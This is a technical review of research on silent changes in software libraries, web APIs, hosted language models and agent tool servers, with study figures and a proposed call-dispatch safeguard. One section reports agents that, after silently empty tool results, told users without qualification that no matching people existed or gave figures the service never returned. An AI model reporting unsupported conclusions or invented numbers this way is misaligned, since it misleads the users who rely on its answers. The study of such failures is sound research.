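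Another comparison suggests that the tests miss a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Java libraries, changes in behavior were three to four times as common per function as signature breaks. The order reverses among callers. Kong and colleagues cite a figure of 11.58% of Java updates for breaking changes that affect the caller, compared with the 2.30% for changed behavior that made tests fail. The simpler explanation is that a compiler checks every use of a signature, while a test checks only what its author thought of, though callers might also happen to avoid the functions whose behavior changes.

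A silent change can also cause an error years later. In November 2015, a bug fix in ember-cli-qunit, a testing add-on for a web framework, changed the type of object that one function returned. Nothing broke until August 2018, when another package, broccoli-plugin, became stricter about the objects it accepted. Together, the two changes made a third package impossible to install. Anyone who had run that package's tests in 2016 would have recorded the 2015 change as harmless.

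For these reasons, the number of failed assertions is a lower bound on the silent changes that reach callers. The total number of failing tests is a lower bound on behavioral changes, but it includes exceptions, so it can't be used to count silent ones. Neither count measures harm. The parentheses that Terser added made a test fail, but they make no difference to most programs.

### Callers that rely on a changed default

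Researchers can look for silent changes to defaults, like the one in GitHub's server, without running any tests, because a caller is exposed only if its code leaves the argument out. In *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024) found 93 changed defaults in three Python libraries: scikit-learn for machine learning, pandas for tables of data, and NumPy for numerical calculations. They then checked more than 500,000 programs for code that relied on one of those defaults.

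| Library | Changed defaults | Of which mainly affected behavior | Callers exposed to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 77 | 58 | 35% |
| pandas | 11 | 5 | 21% |
| NumPy | 5 | 4 | 0.13% |

The number of changes is a poor guide to the number of callers exposed. Pandas had about twice as many changed defaults as NumPy, but its changes exposed about 160 times the share of callers. Exposure depends much more on which functions change, and a few widely used ones can account for most of it.

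One of the 77 changes in scikit-learn shows how much a default can matter. The class `SVC` learns to sort items into categories. By default, it measures how similar two items x and y are with the formula

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

which gives 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The argument `gamma` (γ) controls how quickly the similarity falls. Up to version 0.21, the default was `auto`, which sets γ to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of columns in the data. In version 0.22, the developers changed the default to `scale`, which sets γ to 1/(*n* × *v*), where *v* is the variance of all the values in the data.

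Montandon and colleagues wrote a short script that trains `SVC` to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and doesn't mention `gamma`. The data has about 130,000 columns, one for each word, and each post is a row of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The squared distance between two posts can therefore be at most 2. The two defaults lead to very different similarities:

- With `auto`, γ is 1/130,000, or about 0.000008. Even two posts with no words in common have a similarity of exp(−0.000015), which is 0.99998. All the posts look almost identical to the classifier.
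- With `scale`, the variance is close to 1/*n*, because the squares in each row add up to 1 and most entries are zero. This makes γ about 1. Two posts with no words in common now have a similarity of exp(−2), or 0.14, so the classifier can tell them apart.

The script sorted posts into 20 topics with an accuracy of 0.05 on version 0.21, the same as random guessing, and 0.82 on version 0.22. It finished without an error on both.

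This change helped the caller, but the same difference between versions can also hurt. If someone develops the script on version 0.22 and sends it to a colleague with version 0.21, its results will be guesses on the colleague's machine. This can easily happen with notebooks, which mix code and text, are often used by data scientists, and made up the scikit-learn sample. Montandon and colleagues cite a study that found fewer than 14% of public notebooks come with a file listing the libraries they need. The others run with whatever version is installed.

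A caller can be exposed to a change without being harmed by it. Of the 93 changes, 26 mainly affected something other than behavior, such as speed or appearance. Few of the rest are likely to matter as much as `gamma` did in this example, and a notebook that nobody runs again is unaffected. The 35% also covers changes from several years of releases. Version 0.22 alone introduced 43 of scikit-learn's 77 changed defaults, so the risk to a caller depended heavily on whether they upgraded from an earlier version to 0.22 or later.

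However, the search covered only changes to defaults, and only those noted in the documentation. The scikit-learn developers have to add a note whenever they change a default, and Montandon and colleagues searched for these notes, so they would have missed any change made without one.

### How often developers announce the change

Estimates of how many changes developers document range from about a quarter to nearly all. Kong and colleagues found documentation for 165 of the 173 commits (95.4%) that broke a library's own tests. *Who Broke Me?* cites Mostafa and colleagues' finding that developers had documented only 27.7% of the behavioral incompatibilities in their study of Java libraries.

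The two samples contain different changes. An edit that breaks a library's own tests is hard for its developers to miss, because they have to repair the tests before the next release. Most of the npm projects also used a commit message format with a standard label for breaking changes. Both conditions would tend to raise the rate of documentation. Developers can't announce a change they haven't noticed, so the rate for changes that no test catches is probably much lower than 95%.

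The timing of documentation also matters. Venturini and colleagues found some documentation for 78.1% of their 64 cases, but this included problem reports and descriptions of the eventual fix. Only 23 cases (36%) had an entry in a changelog, the list of changes that accompanies a release, when the change was introduced. Someone who read every changelog before upgrading would have had no warning of the other 41.

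Problems that nobody announces can last a long time, even when a test fails. In half of the 64 cases, the developers who caused the break fixed it, after a median of seven days. When callers had to adapt their own code, they took a median of 134 days. Mostafa and colleagues found that 18% of the bugs in callers' programs caused by behavioral incompatibilities remained unfixed. Finding the cause seems to be most of the difficulty, since Ochoa and colleagues cite a study in which simple edits, such as replacing an argument, could fix 67% of such bugs.

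Some developers announce silent changes systematically. The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 0.24* (2020) have a section called "Changed models", which lists the methods that may produce a different model from the same data and settings. Callers who read the list still have to find out whether their program uses any of those methods, and whether the new result differs enough to matter.

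## How web APIs change, and when an outdated call is accepted

Callers of a web API usually can't keep using an old version for long, because the code runs on the provider's computers and the provider decides when to replace it. Yasmin, Tian and Yang (2020), in *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs*, note that a web service stops working for everyone when its provider shuts it down, whereas every caller of a library can keep a local copy. Espinha, Zaidman and Gross (2014), in *Web API Fragility*, report that some providers have given callers as little as four months to move to a new version.

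Outsiders also can't compare the old code with the new, the way researchers could with libraries and GitHub's MCP server. Most providers of web services keep their code private, and the old version often stops running when the new one replaces it. Researchers therefore mostly study the specifications that providers publish, usually in the OpenAPI format. An OpenAPI specification lists the addresses, or paths, that accept requests, the parameters each request can have, and the structure of the responses. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (Lercher, Glock and colleagues, 2023) notes that it describes an API's structure but not its behavior. Tool definitions, which do much the same job for an agent's tools, have the same gap.

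### What edits to specifications show

In *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, Serbout and Pautasso (2024) studied the specification histories of 3,075 web APIs on GitHub. They compared the specifications before and after 16,053 version number changes and found 506,273 edits, which they sorted into 195 types. They classified 96 types as breaking and 66 as non-breaking. The other 33 could be either, depending on how strictly the caller and the service check each other's messages.

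| Breaking edit to the specification | Edits | APIs | Likely result of an old call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of a value in the response changed | 23,048 | 714 | Accepted, but the response has a different form |
| Possible value removed from the response | 21,210 | 319 | Accepted, but one answer no longer occurs |
| Path removed without deprecation | 15,877 | 1,211 | Error |
| Required value removed from the response | 12,587 | 409 | Accepted, but the response lacks the value |
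| Allowed value removed from the request | 9,438 | 223 | Error if the service checks the value |

Serbout and Pautasso didn't call the services, so the last column is an inference from the type of edit. It suggests that many edits they count as breaking are silent changes. Nine of the 14 most frequent types of breaking edit concern only the response, and these account for 83,887 of the 151,329 breaking edits, or 55%.

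Some "non-breaking" edits are silent changes too. Developers removed an optional value from a response 34,172 times, in 826 APIs. Callers who relied on such a value, though they shouldn't have, would get less information without an error.

Whether a caller detects a changed response depends on how its code handles it. Espinha and colleagues tested this with 48 popular Android apps, using a program that sat between each app and its web API and altered the responses. Adding fields caused no problems. When they removed fields until the app crashed or no data was left, only 10 apps crashed. Changing the type of a value crashed three. When they replaced the response with an empty message, four apps displayed a message that the search had found nothing. The empty message was actually a fault, since even a search without results would normally have returned some text.

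The counts of edits can't be turned into a rate of silent changes. Developers sometimes edit a specification only to correct a mistake in it, and they can change the service without touching the specification. The edits are also very unevenly spread across releases. Minor releases contained about nine breaking edits on average, but one contained 2,508. The counts also depend on how edits are classified. Breaking edits were somewhat rarer than non-breaking ones in the 2024 study, but 2.44 times as common as non-breaking ones in Serbout's doctoral thesis, which uses over 200 types of change.

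In the specifications, version numbers were a poor guide to whether a web API change was breaking. About 51% of patch-level changes contained at least one breaking edit, compared with 50% of minor and 54% of major ones. In the Java libraries that Zhang and colleagues studied, by contrast, signature breaks were more than three times as common in minor releases as in patches.

Callers rarely get any other warning. Yasmin and colleagues examined 251 API versions that broke compatibility with the previous version. In 87.3% of cases, the previous version had not marked any operation as deprecated. They also found that only three of 219 APIs with deprecated parts used special headers or error codes to inform callers still using those parts. A warning in the response to a call would reach an agent even if it never rereads the documentation.

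In *How Does Web Service API Evolution Affect Clients?*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2013) analyzed 256 changed elements in five popular web APIs and grouped them into 16 patterns. They also identified six problems for callers that don't arise with libraries. Lercher and colleagues cite the 2013 study's finding that more than 80% of the changes were refactorings, which are meant to reorganize software without altering what it does. Like the npm sample, this one doesn't show how often changes occur.

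### When developers don't regard a change as breaking

Lercher and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, architects and managers who worked on microservices at 11 companies. Microservices are small services that call one another through APIs and together form a larger system. All 17 regarded structural changes, such as deleting or renaming a field, as breaking. Only five treated changes in behavior, such as switching a timestamp to a different time zone, as potentially breaking. Some of the others deliberately changed behavior to avoid a structural change. For example, a team that declares every field optional can later leave one empty and still comply with its own specification.

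This attitude weakens the protection that versions offer. All 17 gave their APIs version numbers, and 13 kept several versions running at once, typically two to eight, so callers could stay on an old one for a while. But they created a new version only for changes they considered breaking and added the rest directly to the latest version. If a developer doesn't consider a new time zone a breaking change, callers of the latest version get it without choosing to upgrade.

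Developers also change behavior by accident. Nine of the 17 said that edits to their code had affected an API unexpectedly, and four found changes in behavior especially hard to catch because they had no tools for it. The researchers recruited participants through former colleagues, so five out of 17 is a poor estimate of how common the attitude is. But if it is even somewhat widespread, many silent changes will not show up in either the specification or the version number.

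None of these studies gives a rate of silent changes for web APIs. Chen and colleagues, who review both web APIs and libraries, list detecting behavioral breaks at scale as an open challenge.

### Services that researchers called repeatedly

An outside researcher has to send the same request repeatedly and compare the responses to see a change in behavior. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, tested the image-labeling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft this way, anonymizing them as A, B and C. Each service takes an image and returns labels, such as "dog" or "indoor", each with a confidence score. The researchers submitted three sets of images every one to two weeks for 11 months. The sets contained 30 photographs, 1,650 photographs from their research group's personal collections, and 5,000 images from a public dataset.

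Service A changed its top label for 16.19% of the images from the personal collections and 5.85% of the public images. When the label stayed the same, its confidence score typically changed by less than a millionth, so random variation is unlikely to have caused the new labels, except where two labels were almost tied.

Services A and C also suddenly changed the capitalization of their labels. The researchers converted everything to lowercase before comparing, so the 16% excludes these changes. A program that looked for the exact text of a label could have stopped finding it, even though every call succeeded.

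Cummaudo and colleagues conclude that developers had no way to see these changes, and recommend that providers let callers request the model from a particular date. They don't say whether the new labels were better, so some callers may have benefited. The percentages measure how many inputs were affected, not how often the provider updated the service, and a single update could have changed all the labels.

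Researchers have also measured how hosted language models, another kind of web API, change over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved considerably on the same task. Both made more formatting mistakes in code in June, which can stop a program from using the output. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a baseline from that study, in which a single version contradicted its earlier answer only 2.8% to 7.0% of the time when asked again.

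Callers could tell those versions apart by date, but some model names are aliases that the provider can point at a new version without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

The closest thing to a measured rate comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the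 single letter "x" and recorded these values for the first token of the reply.

The values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because providers process requests in batches and on different machines. The test therefore compares averages. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in an earlier and a later sample, and *n* is the number of different tokens in the two samples, the distance between them is

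S = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, summed over all *n* tokens.

The test checks whether S is larger than chance would produce by mixing the two samples, splitting them at random many times, and calculating S for each split. If few of the random splits give a value as large as the original S, the endpoint has probably changed.

The six providers with the most frequent changes ran 147 of the 189 endpoints. Across those 147, this method found 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years of tracking, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The six providers' individual rates ranged from 0.8 to 2.2. The average across all 189 endpoints must be lower.

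Many of these changes may have made no practical difference, because the method can detect a single step of additional training and also detects changes in the hardware or software running the same model. It works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. Changes may be more or less frequent at the rest.

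*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. It uses short prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, a model starts its response to most prompts with the same token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it always gives the same one. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most.

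Both methods show that something has changed, but not what. Repeatedly testing particular abilities reveals more about how the change affects a caller, but *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that this is usually too expensive to do across many models and providers. Even serious changes can go unnoticed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to one of its Claude models and went undetected for weeks.

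These findings apply directly to tools that use a model, such as one that labels images or summarizes documents. They give no reason to expect the same rate from a tool that looks up database records.

### What a service does with a value it doesn't recognize

When a change makes an old call invalid, the service should reject the call, but many services don't. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four calls to a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. The calls differed only in how they expressed two filters, seniority and company size.

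| `seniority` | `employees_range` | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned the standard success code. In the second, the service didn't recognize `vice_president` and returned nobody, the same result it would give if no company of that size had a vice president. In the third, the range contained a hyphen where the service requires a comma. The service apparently ignored the filter, because it returned the same number of results as with no range at all. This mistake is harder to notice because the caller gets a long list of real people, most of whom work at companies of the wrong size.

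SilentProbe looks for such failures automatically. For each parameter, it makes one call without the filter, one with a valid value, and one with an altered value. The alterations imitate mistakes a language model might make, such as a synonym, different capitalization, a different format or a misspelled parameter name. The program then compares how many results each call returns and which five come first.

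| Result of the altered call | Classification |
|---|---|
| The call is rejected | Honest error |
| Same as with the valid value | Correctly interpreted |
| Nothing, although the valid value finds something | Silent empty result |
| Same as without the filter | Silently dropped filter |
| Anything else | Silent reinterpretation |

The comparison is only informative under certain conditions, so Li and colleagues added several controls:

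- They excluded a parameter if the valid value gave the same results as no filter, because an ignored filter would then look the same as a working one.
- They excluded it if the service rejected the supposedly valid value, or if the call without the filter found nothing.
- They made the unfiltered call twice to measure normal variation. One search returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042.
- They repeated every rejected call, because one vendor used the same error code for invalid input and for too many requests.

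These controls reduced 135 parameters to 71. The first control probably makes the services look better than they are, because some of the 42 parameters it removed may never work.

Li and colleagues scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. What best predicted the outcome was how the vendor had stated the constraint. Some constraints are machine-checkable, meaning that the schema contains a list of allowed values, a format or a numerical limit that a program can enforce. Others appear only in the description, as a sentence for the reader. Leaving out the calls that the services interpreted correctly, the results were:

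| Form of the constraint | Honest errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 17 | 44 |

The first row is weaker evidence about the vendors than it seems, because the researchers reached all of them through Monid, an aggregation layer that offers many companies' APIs through one account. Monid checks each call against the schema before passing it on, and it raised 110 of the 111 errors itself. This shows that a schema works when something enforces it. A service that publishes a list of allowed values but never checks them could still fail silently.

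Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the organization that runs Monid, and argue that their findings reflect badly on the vendors without making the layer look good. But two results do make such a layer look useful. Its own check produced nearly all the errors that correctly reported a problem, and its messages listed the allowed values, while the vendors' messages only identified the input as invalid. To their credit, the researchers released an identifier for every call so that others can retrieve its record.

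The evidence is also limited because the 219 calls tested only 71 parameters, about three calls for each, and calls that test the same parameter are likely to fail in the same way. The study covered only calls that read data and cost at most two cents, so it provides no evidence on calls that create or alter something, where a silent failure could do more damage.

Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public OpenAPI specifications unrelated to Monid. Of the 721,320 parameters in them, 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint, and 7.5% had a list of allowed values. Many parameters, such as a person's name, can reasonably take any text, so a missing constraint isn't always dangerous. But 40.1% of the specifications described at least one constraint in prose that was missing from the schema, which is a better sign of trouble than the share of parameters without constraints.

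A search found lists of values that appeared only in prose for 0.3% of the public parameters and 2.4% of those offered through Monid. Li and colleagues suspect that programs generate many public specifications from source code and copy lists of values automatically, whereas people who write descriptions for agents tend to explain the values in a sentence. If they are right, the public figure understates how common the problem is in agent tools.

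### How agents handled the failures

Li and colleagues then gave 12 language models from eight families ordinary tasks, such as finding engineers at US companies, and ran the models' calls on the live services. The people-search service could filter by department. It described the parameter as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", although it accepted at least 16 other values. "Engineering" was not one of them, and calls with that value returned no results.

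In tasks that depended on this filter, all 88 calls used a value that the service didn't recognize. When a description listed all the values, the same models made only 9 such mistakes in 178 calls. The models were able to follow a list, so the difference came from the information they had been given.

In a separate test, the models saw the results of their calls and could try again before answering the user. In 94 runs, the last result was empty because of an unrecognized value:

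- The model tried a different value in 11 runs (12%), which Li and colleagues count as noticing the failure. None of these attempts found the right value.
- In 41% of runs, the model told the user that no such people existed. In 28%, it did so without any qualification. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies."
- In 12%, it gave a figure that the service had not returned.

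The 12% figure may understate how often the models detected a possible problem, because most answers contained some caution and a model could have detected one without trying again. But retrying didn't help. One model searched for information security staff under "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service filed them under "it". Another removed the filter and received 42,619,384 unfiltered results.

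Adding the list of accepted values to the schema, with no other change, reduced failures on the department filter from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The list helped mainly by telling the models what to write. Across all the tests with such lists, only 3 of 395 calls used a value outside them, so a validator would have rejected few calls.

Tests with two other vendors produced no empty results but revealed another failure. A car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested used cars in all 23 calls and got plausible results for the wrong search. SilentProbe can't detect this mistake because the call is valid and the filter works, so finding it requires knowing what the user wanted.

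### From altered calls to changed APIs

Li and colleagues altered calls to unchanged APIs, but some API changes would have the same effect. For example, an agent might still send `vp` after a provider replaces that value with `vice_president`, so the service no longer recognizes it. If the schema lists the values and something enforces it, the call fails with an error message that can tell the agent what to send. If the values appear only in prose, the experiment suggests the call is more likely to return an empty or unfiltered result.

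An outdated call can also be accepted after a provider renames or removes an optional parameter. Li and colleagues sent five endpoints a parameter that wasn't in the schema, and four ignored it and returned normal results. An agent that still used the old name of a filter would get unfiltered results and no error.

Real changes may be less silent than this because a provider that renames a value knows callers use the old one and can keep accepting it. Vendors had no such reason to support the values SilentProbe made up. However, a validator may check calls against an outdated copy of the schema. If an intermediary such as Monid did this, it would approve the old value and pass it to a service that no longer recognized it.

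Better schemas would make some outdated calls fail with an error instead of silently changing meaning. But a schema can't detect changes that leave the old call valid, such as GitHub's new default for `private` or the new labels from the image services.

The 44 failures in 61 calls therefore give a rough probability that a service fails to report an existing mismatch when the constraint is stated only in prose. To estimate how often agents run into such failures, we also need to know how often providers change the values they accept. In Serbout and Pautasso's data, which come closest to measuring this, developers removed an allowed value from requests in 252 of the 16,053 version changes, or about 1.6%. But those values were in the machine-readable part of the specification, where a validator could catch an outdated call. Nobody has counted how often providers change values that they describe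 only in prose.

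## How fast agent tool servers change

Developers publish many MCP servers as packages with numbered versions, like libraries. Others run only on the provider's computers, like web APIs. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed both kinds before testing how agents cope with altered tools.

The packages came from npm, matched to server names collected from the hosting platforms Smithery and ModelScope and from lists on GitHub. Removing servers that wouldn't run left 515, with 9,273 versions and 6,436 different tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%.

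The paper describes this 54.6% as "modified or deprecated" in the survey itself, but as "deleted or replaced" in the introduction. The difference matters because deleting a tool causes an obvious failure, while modifying one may not. The survey's wording fits the breakdown better. If it is correct, developers had modified about 42% of the tools they kept.

The survey doesn't give a rate per release, but a rough one follows from its totals. The servers averaged 18 versions, or 17 updates after the first. If every update had the same chance *r* of modifying or removing a given tool, then

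1 − (1 − *r*)^17 = 0.546,

which makes *r* about 4.5%. Splitting this in the same proportion as the totals gives about 2.7% for modifications and 1.8% for removals. These figures ignore differences between servers, and they count a tool that developers edited ten times only once.

The same six kinds of change were the most common in both the npm packages and Smithery's remote servers. The right-hand column below is an inference from the type of change.

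| Change | Likely result of an old call |
|---|---|
| Rewritten tool description | Accepted; the behavior may or may not have changed |
| Rewritten argument description | Accepted; the behavior may or may not have changed |
| New tool | Same as before |
| New optional argument | Accepted; the result depends on the default |
| New tool description and new optional argument | Accepted; the result depends on the default |
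| Tool replaced by a new implementation | Error if the name or required arguments differ, otherwise accepted |

Most of these edits leave old calls valid, so few would cause an error. But not all of them are silent changes, because a developer who rewrites a description may be documenting a new default, as GitHub did for `private`, or just improving a sentence.

### Servers that stop responding

Liu, Hu and colleagues also tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The most common problems were "bad request" errors (18.9%) and internal server errors (16.7%). The researchers blame incompatible updates, although an abandoned project or an expired account could produce the same errors.

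In a more recent study, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found losses of a similar size. They contacted a random sample of 1,000 remote servers from the official MCP registry, the protocol's public list of servers, on 24 October and again on 24 November. The number they couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119. Of the 960 that had responded in October, 85 (8.9%) were unreachable a month later, compared with a decline of about 12% a month on Smithery. Because they checked on only two dates, they couldn't tell a temporary outage in November from a permanent closure.

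These failures are loud, so they don't add to the number of silent changes.

### A few servers account for most changes

Changes in the official registry are also spread unevenly. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026 and compared each server's entry over time. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed. Over the whole period, about 75% did not change, while the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes.

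This clustering makes a daily rate misleading. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If the changes had fallen on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would have been

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 35.8%,

which is three times the measured figure. In reality, many of the changes were repeat edits to the same entries. Age matters too. Among servers that Bharti could follow for their first ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. An agent that uses a few established servers will therefore see far fewer changes than the average suggests, and one that relies on new servers will see more.

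A single operator can also change many servers at once. Between October and November, 27 servers in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' sample began to support the protocol's July revision, and 16 of them shared one internet domain.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the registry in August 2026, when it had 21,643 servers. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, and 4,547 of those had changed their description, packages or address between versions. That is 51.1% of the servers with several versions, but only 21% of all servers. Kraishan describes 40.6% of the servers with several versions as changing "silently", meaning they kept their identifiers while their description or destination changed. This does not show whether old calls behave differently. In most cases, the developers had rewritten the description.

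The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more concerning. Kraishan expects most were routine migrations, but a new host can run different code, and the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server.

Neither study measures changes to tools. A registry entry lists a server's packages and addresses and includes a description of the server of at most 100 characters. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected included a tool definition, so a developer could rewrite every tool on a server without changing the server's entry.

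### How agents did on altered servers

To test agents, Liu, Hu and colleagues needed several working versions of each server. Old releases often failed because of broken dependencies, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write new versions instead. They started with 123 servers that didn't need an access key, which together had 1,272 tools. In each round, the model chose one of eleven "mutation operators" and edited the server's code to match:

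- Four operators change the set of tools. They add a tool, replace one, remove one, or add one and revise the descriptions of related tools.
- Four change a tool's arguments. They add optional arguments, alter the rules for existing ones, remove some, or change the arguments and the tool's description together.
- Three rewrite only descriptions, either of the tool, of its arguments or of both.

Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote test cases to check that the altered tools worked. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, on versions after three rounds of changes, and on versions after five. On average, a task took about four calls, and the agent had 26 tools to choose from. DeepSeek-Chat also graded, from 1 to 10, how well each agent completed its tasks.

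| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Nine of the twelve models did worse after five rounds, and three did slightly better. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested and may do better.

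The losses arose because the new definitions led agents to write different calls. Every agent received the current definitions and had no memory of the earlier tools, so the losses don't measure the effect of outdated knowledge. In one task, the agent had to find trains from Hangzhou to Beijing, and the altered ticket tool had new optional arguments for the minimum and maximum price. GPT-5.4 set both to 0, which ruled out every train, and its score fell from 10 to 4. The operator behind this change is supposed to keep existing calls working, so an agent that repeated the old call should have found the trains.

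Rewriting a tool's description can have a similar effect even though the code stays the same. The researchers estimate that it lowered scores by 0.81 points on average, almost as much as adding a tool (0.96) and much more than removing one (0.13). These estimates are rough because, when several operators had altered a server, the researchers divided the change in score equally among them.

The design also favors the original servers. The researchers wrote the tasks for those servers and kept only tasks that the original tools could complete, so almost any change might lower the score. A second test strengthens this concern. When the researchers ran three models on 50 older versions of real servers, scores were lower than on the current versions by 12.3% for GPT-5.4, 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

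Agents did better with the current versions of the real servers than with the older ones, though the paper treats these results as confirmation that agents struggle when servers evolve. Either the developers had improved their tools, or agents do best on the version the tasks were written for.

The simulated changes may also be larger than real ones. The researchers instructed the model to make "maximum functional/contextual changes" within the server's purpose. When they compared the code edits numerically, the simulated ones resembled real updates about as closely as real updates resembled one another. This suggests the edits are realistic in kind, but not that real servers change as much in five releases. The researchers left out servers that require an access key, which they say usually get more frequent updates.

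Every operator in the benchmark changes something the model can read. So the benchmark can show that agents are sensitive to edits in definitions, but it has no case where a tool's implementation changes but its definition doesn't.

### Different behavior behind the same definition

Kim and Kang found such cases in two released servers.

One is the protocol's reference server for Git, the program that records a project's history. Its `git_diff` tool shows how the project differs from another version named by the caller. In the release of 25 November 2025, a caller could enter a command-line option instead of a version name, and Git would apply it. One such option made the tool, which is meant only to display differences, create a file. The release of 18 December rejected the same call in all three runs.

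The other is DBHub, which connects agents to databases. In version 0.22.2, a call could change a setting stored in a database even when the server was in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the call in all five runs.

Both changes fix security bugs. They are obvious to anyone who upgrades, because a call that used to work now fails. As with GitHub's server, the greater danger is that a call meant for the new release reaches an old copy, which would then write the file or alter the database.

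Kim and Kang also describe a case in which the server accepted the call both times. An agent asked an OpenClaw server for an unfiltered list of tasks in a session that had no tasks. When a reconnection sent the call to a different session, the server returned a task from that session in all three runs. The definition and the call were unchanged, but the result differed because of the session, not a new release. None of the three cases is therefore a pure example of an upgrade that leaves the definition unchanged and makes an accepted call do something else.

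Kim and Kang's other example from a released server is a visible silent change, much like GitHub's. Microsoft's Azure server has a tool that creates Redis databases. Up to version 2.0.0-beta.31, the tool requested a database with public network access. Beta.32 added an option for public access and turned it off by default, so the same call, which leaves the option out, now requests a database without public access. They confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of calls.

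Even an agent that has read the current definition can make a call with unintended effects if the tool changes while the call is waiting to run. Kim and Kang built an artificial tool with an optional recipient and gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model left the recipient out because the definition listed a safe default. While the call was waiting for the user's permission, the researchers changed the default and sent the standard notice that the tool list had changed. The host kept the call as the model had written it, and all 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient.

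This experiment shows that the failure can happen with a real model and host, but not how often it happens. Telling the model to reread the definition may not help, since the host never requested a new tool list in eight trials of that approach.

### Tying a call to the code it was written for

Kim and Kang propose a remedy for waiting calls, which they call *formation-consistent dispatch*. It keeps a record of the implementation that each call was written for:

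1. A gateway in front of the servers attaches a signed credential to each tool definition, identifying the exact release and configuration. The host stores the credential and shows the model only the definition.
2. When the model writes a call, the host saves it with the credential. It can also record one other release as an approved successor.
3. The host sends the call and the credential to the gateway. If the original release is still in service, the gateway reserves it for the call.
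4. If the operators have fully retired the original release, the gateway can use the recorded successor. Without one, it rejects the call, and the model has to write a new call from the current definition.
5. Immediately before the tool acts, a final check confirms that the running code is the release that the gateway selected.

The host has to record the successor when the model writes the call. If someone approves a new release later, the approval applies only to new calls.

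A successor is acceptable if it would do nothing that the call doesn't permit. Let *A* be the effects that the successor would actually have with these arguments, *S* a summary of the effects it could have, and *C* the effects that the call permits. The condition is

*A* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *C*,

meaning that the summary covers every actual effect, and the call permits everything in the summary. A program checks the second part. The first depends on people, who review the tool's code and write a profile of how its arguments lead to effects. An error in the profile could therefore let a harmful call through.

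Kim and Kang tested the system on six calls written for version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server. Three set `private` to `true`, and three left it out. The researchers then retired version 1.4.0, with version 1.3.0 as the possible successor, and compared four policies.

| Policy | Completed with `private: true` | Completed with `private` left out | Requests for a public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run calls only on the original release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
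| Block all calls to the successor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Allow all calls to the successor | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Decide for each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Only the last policy, the proposed one, completed the safe calls and blocked the others. The test used just two different calls, each repeated three times, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would help.

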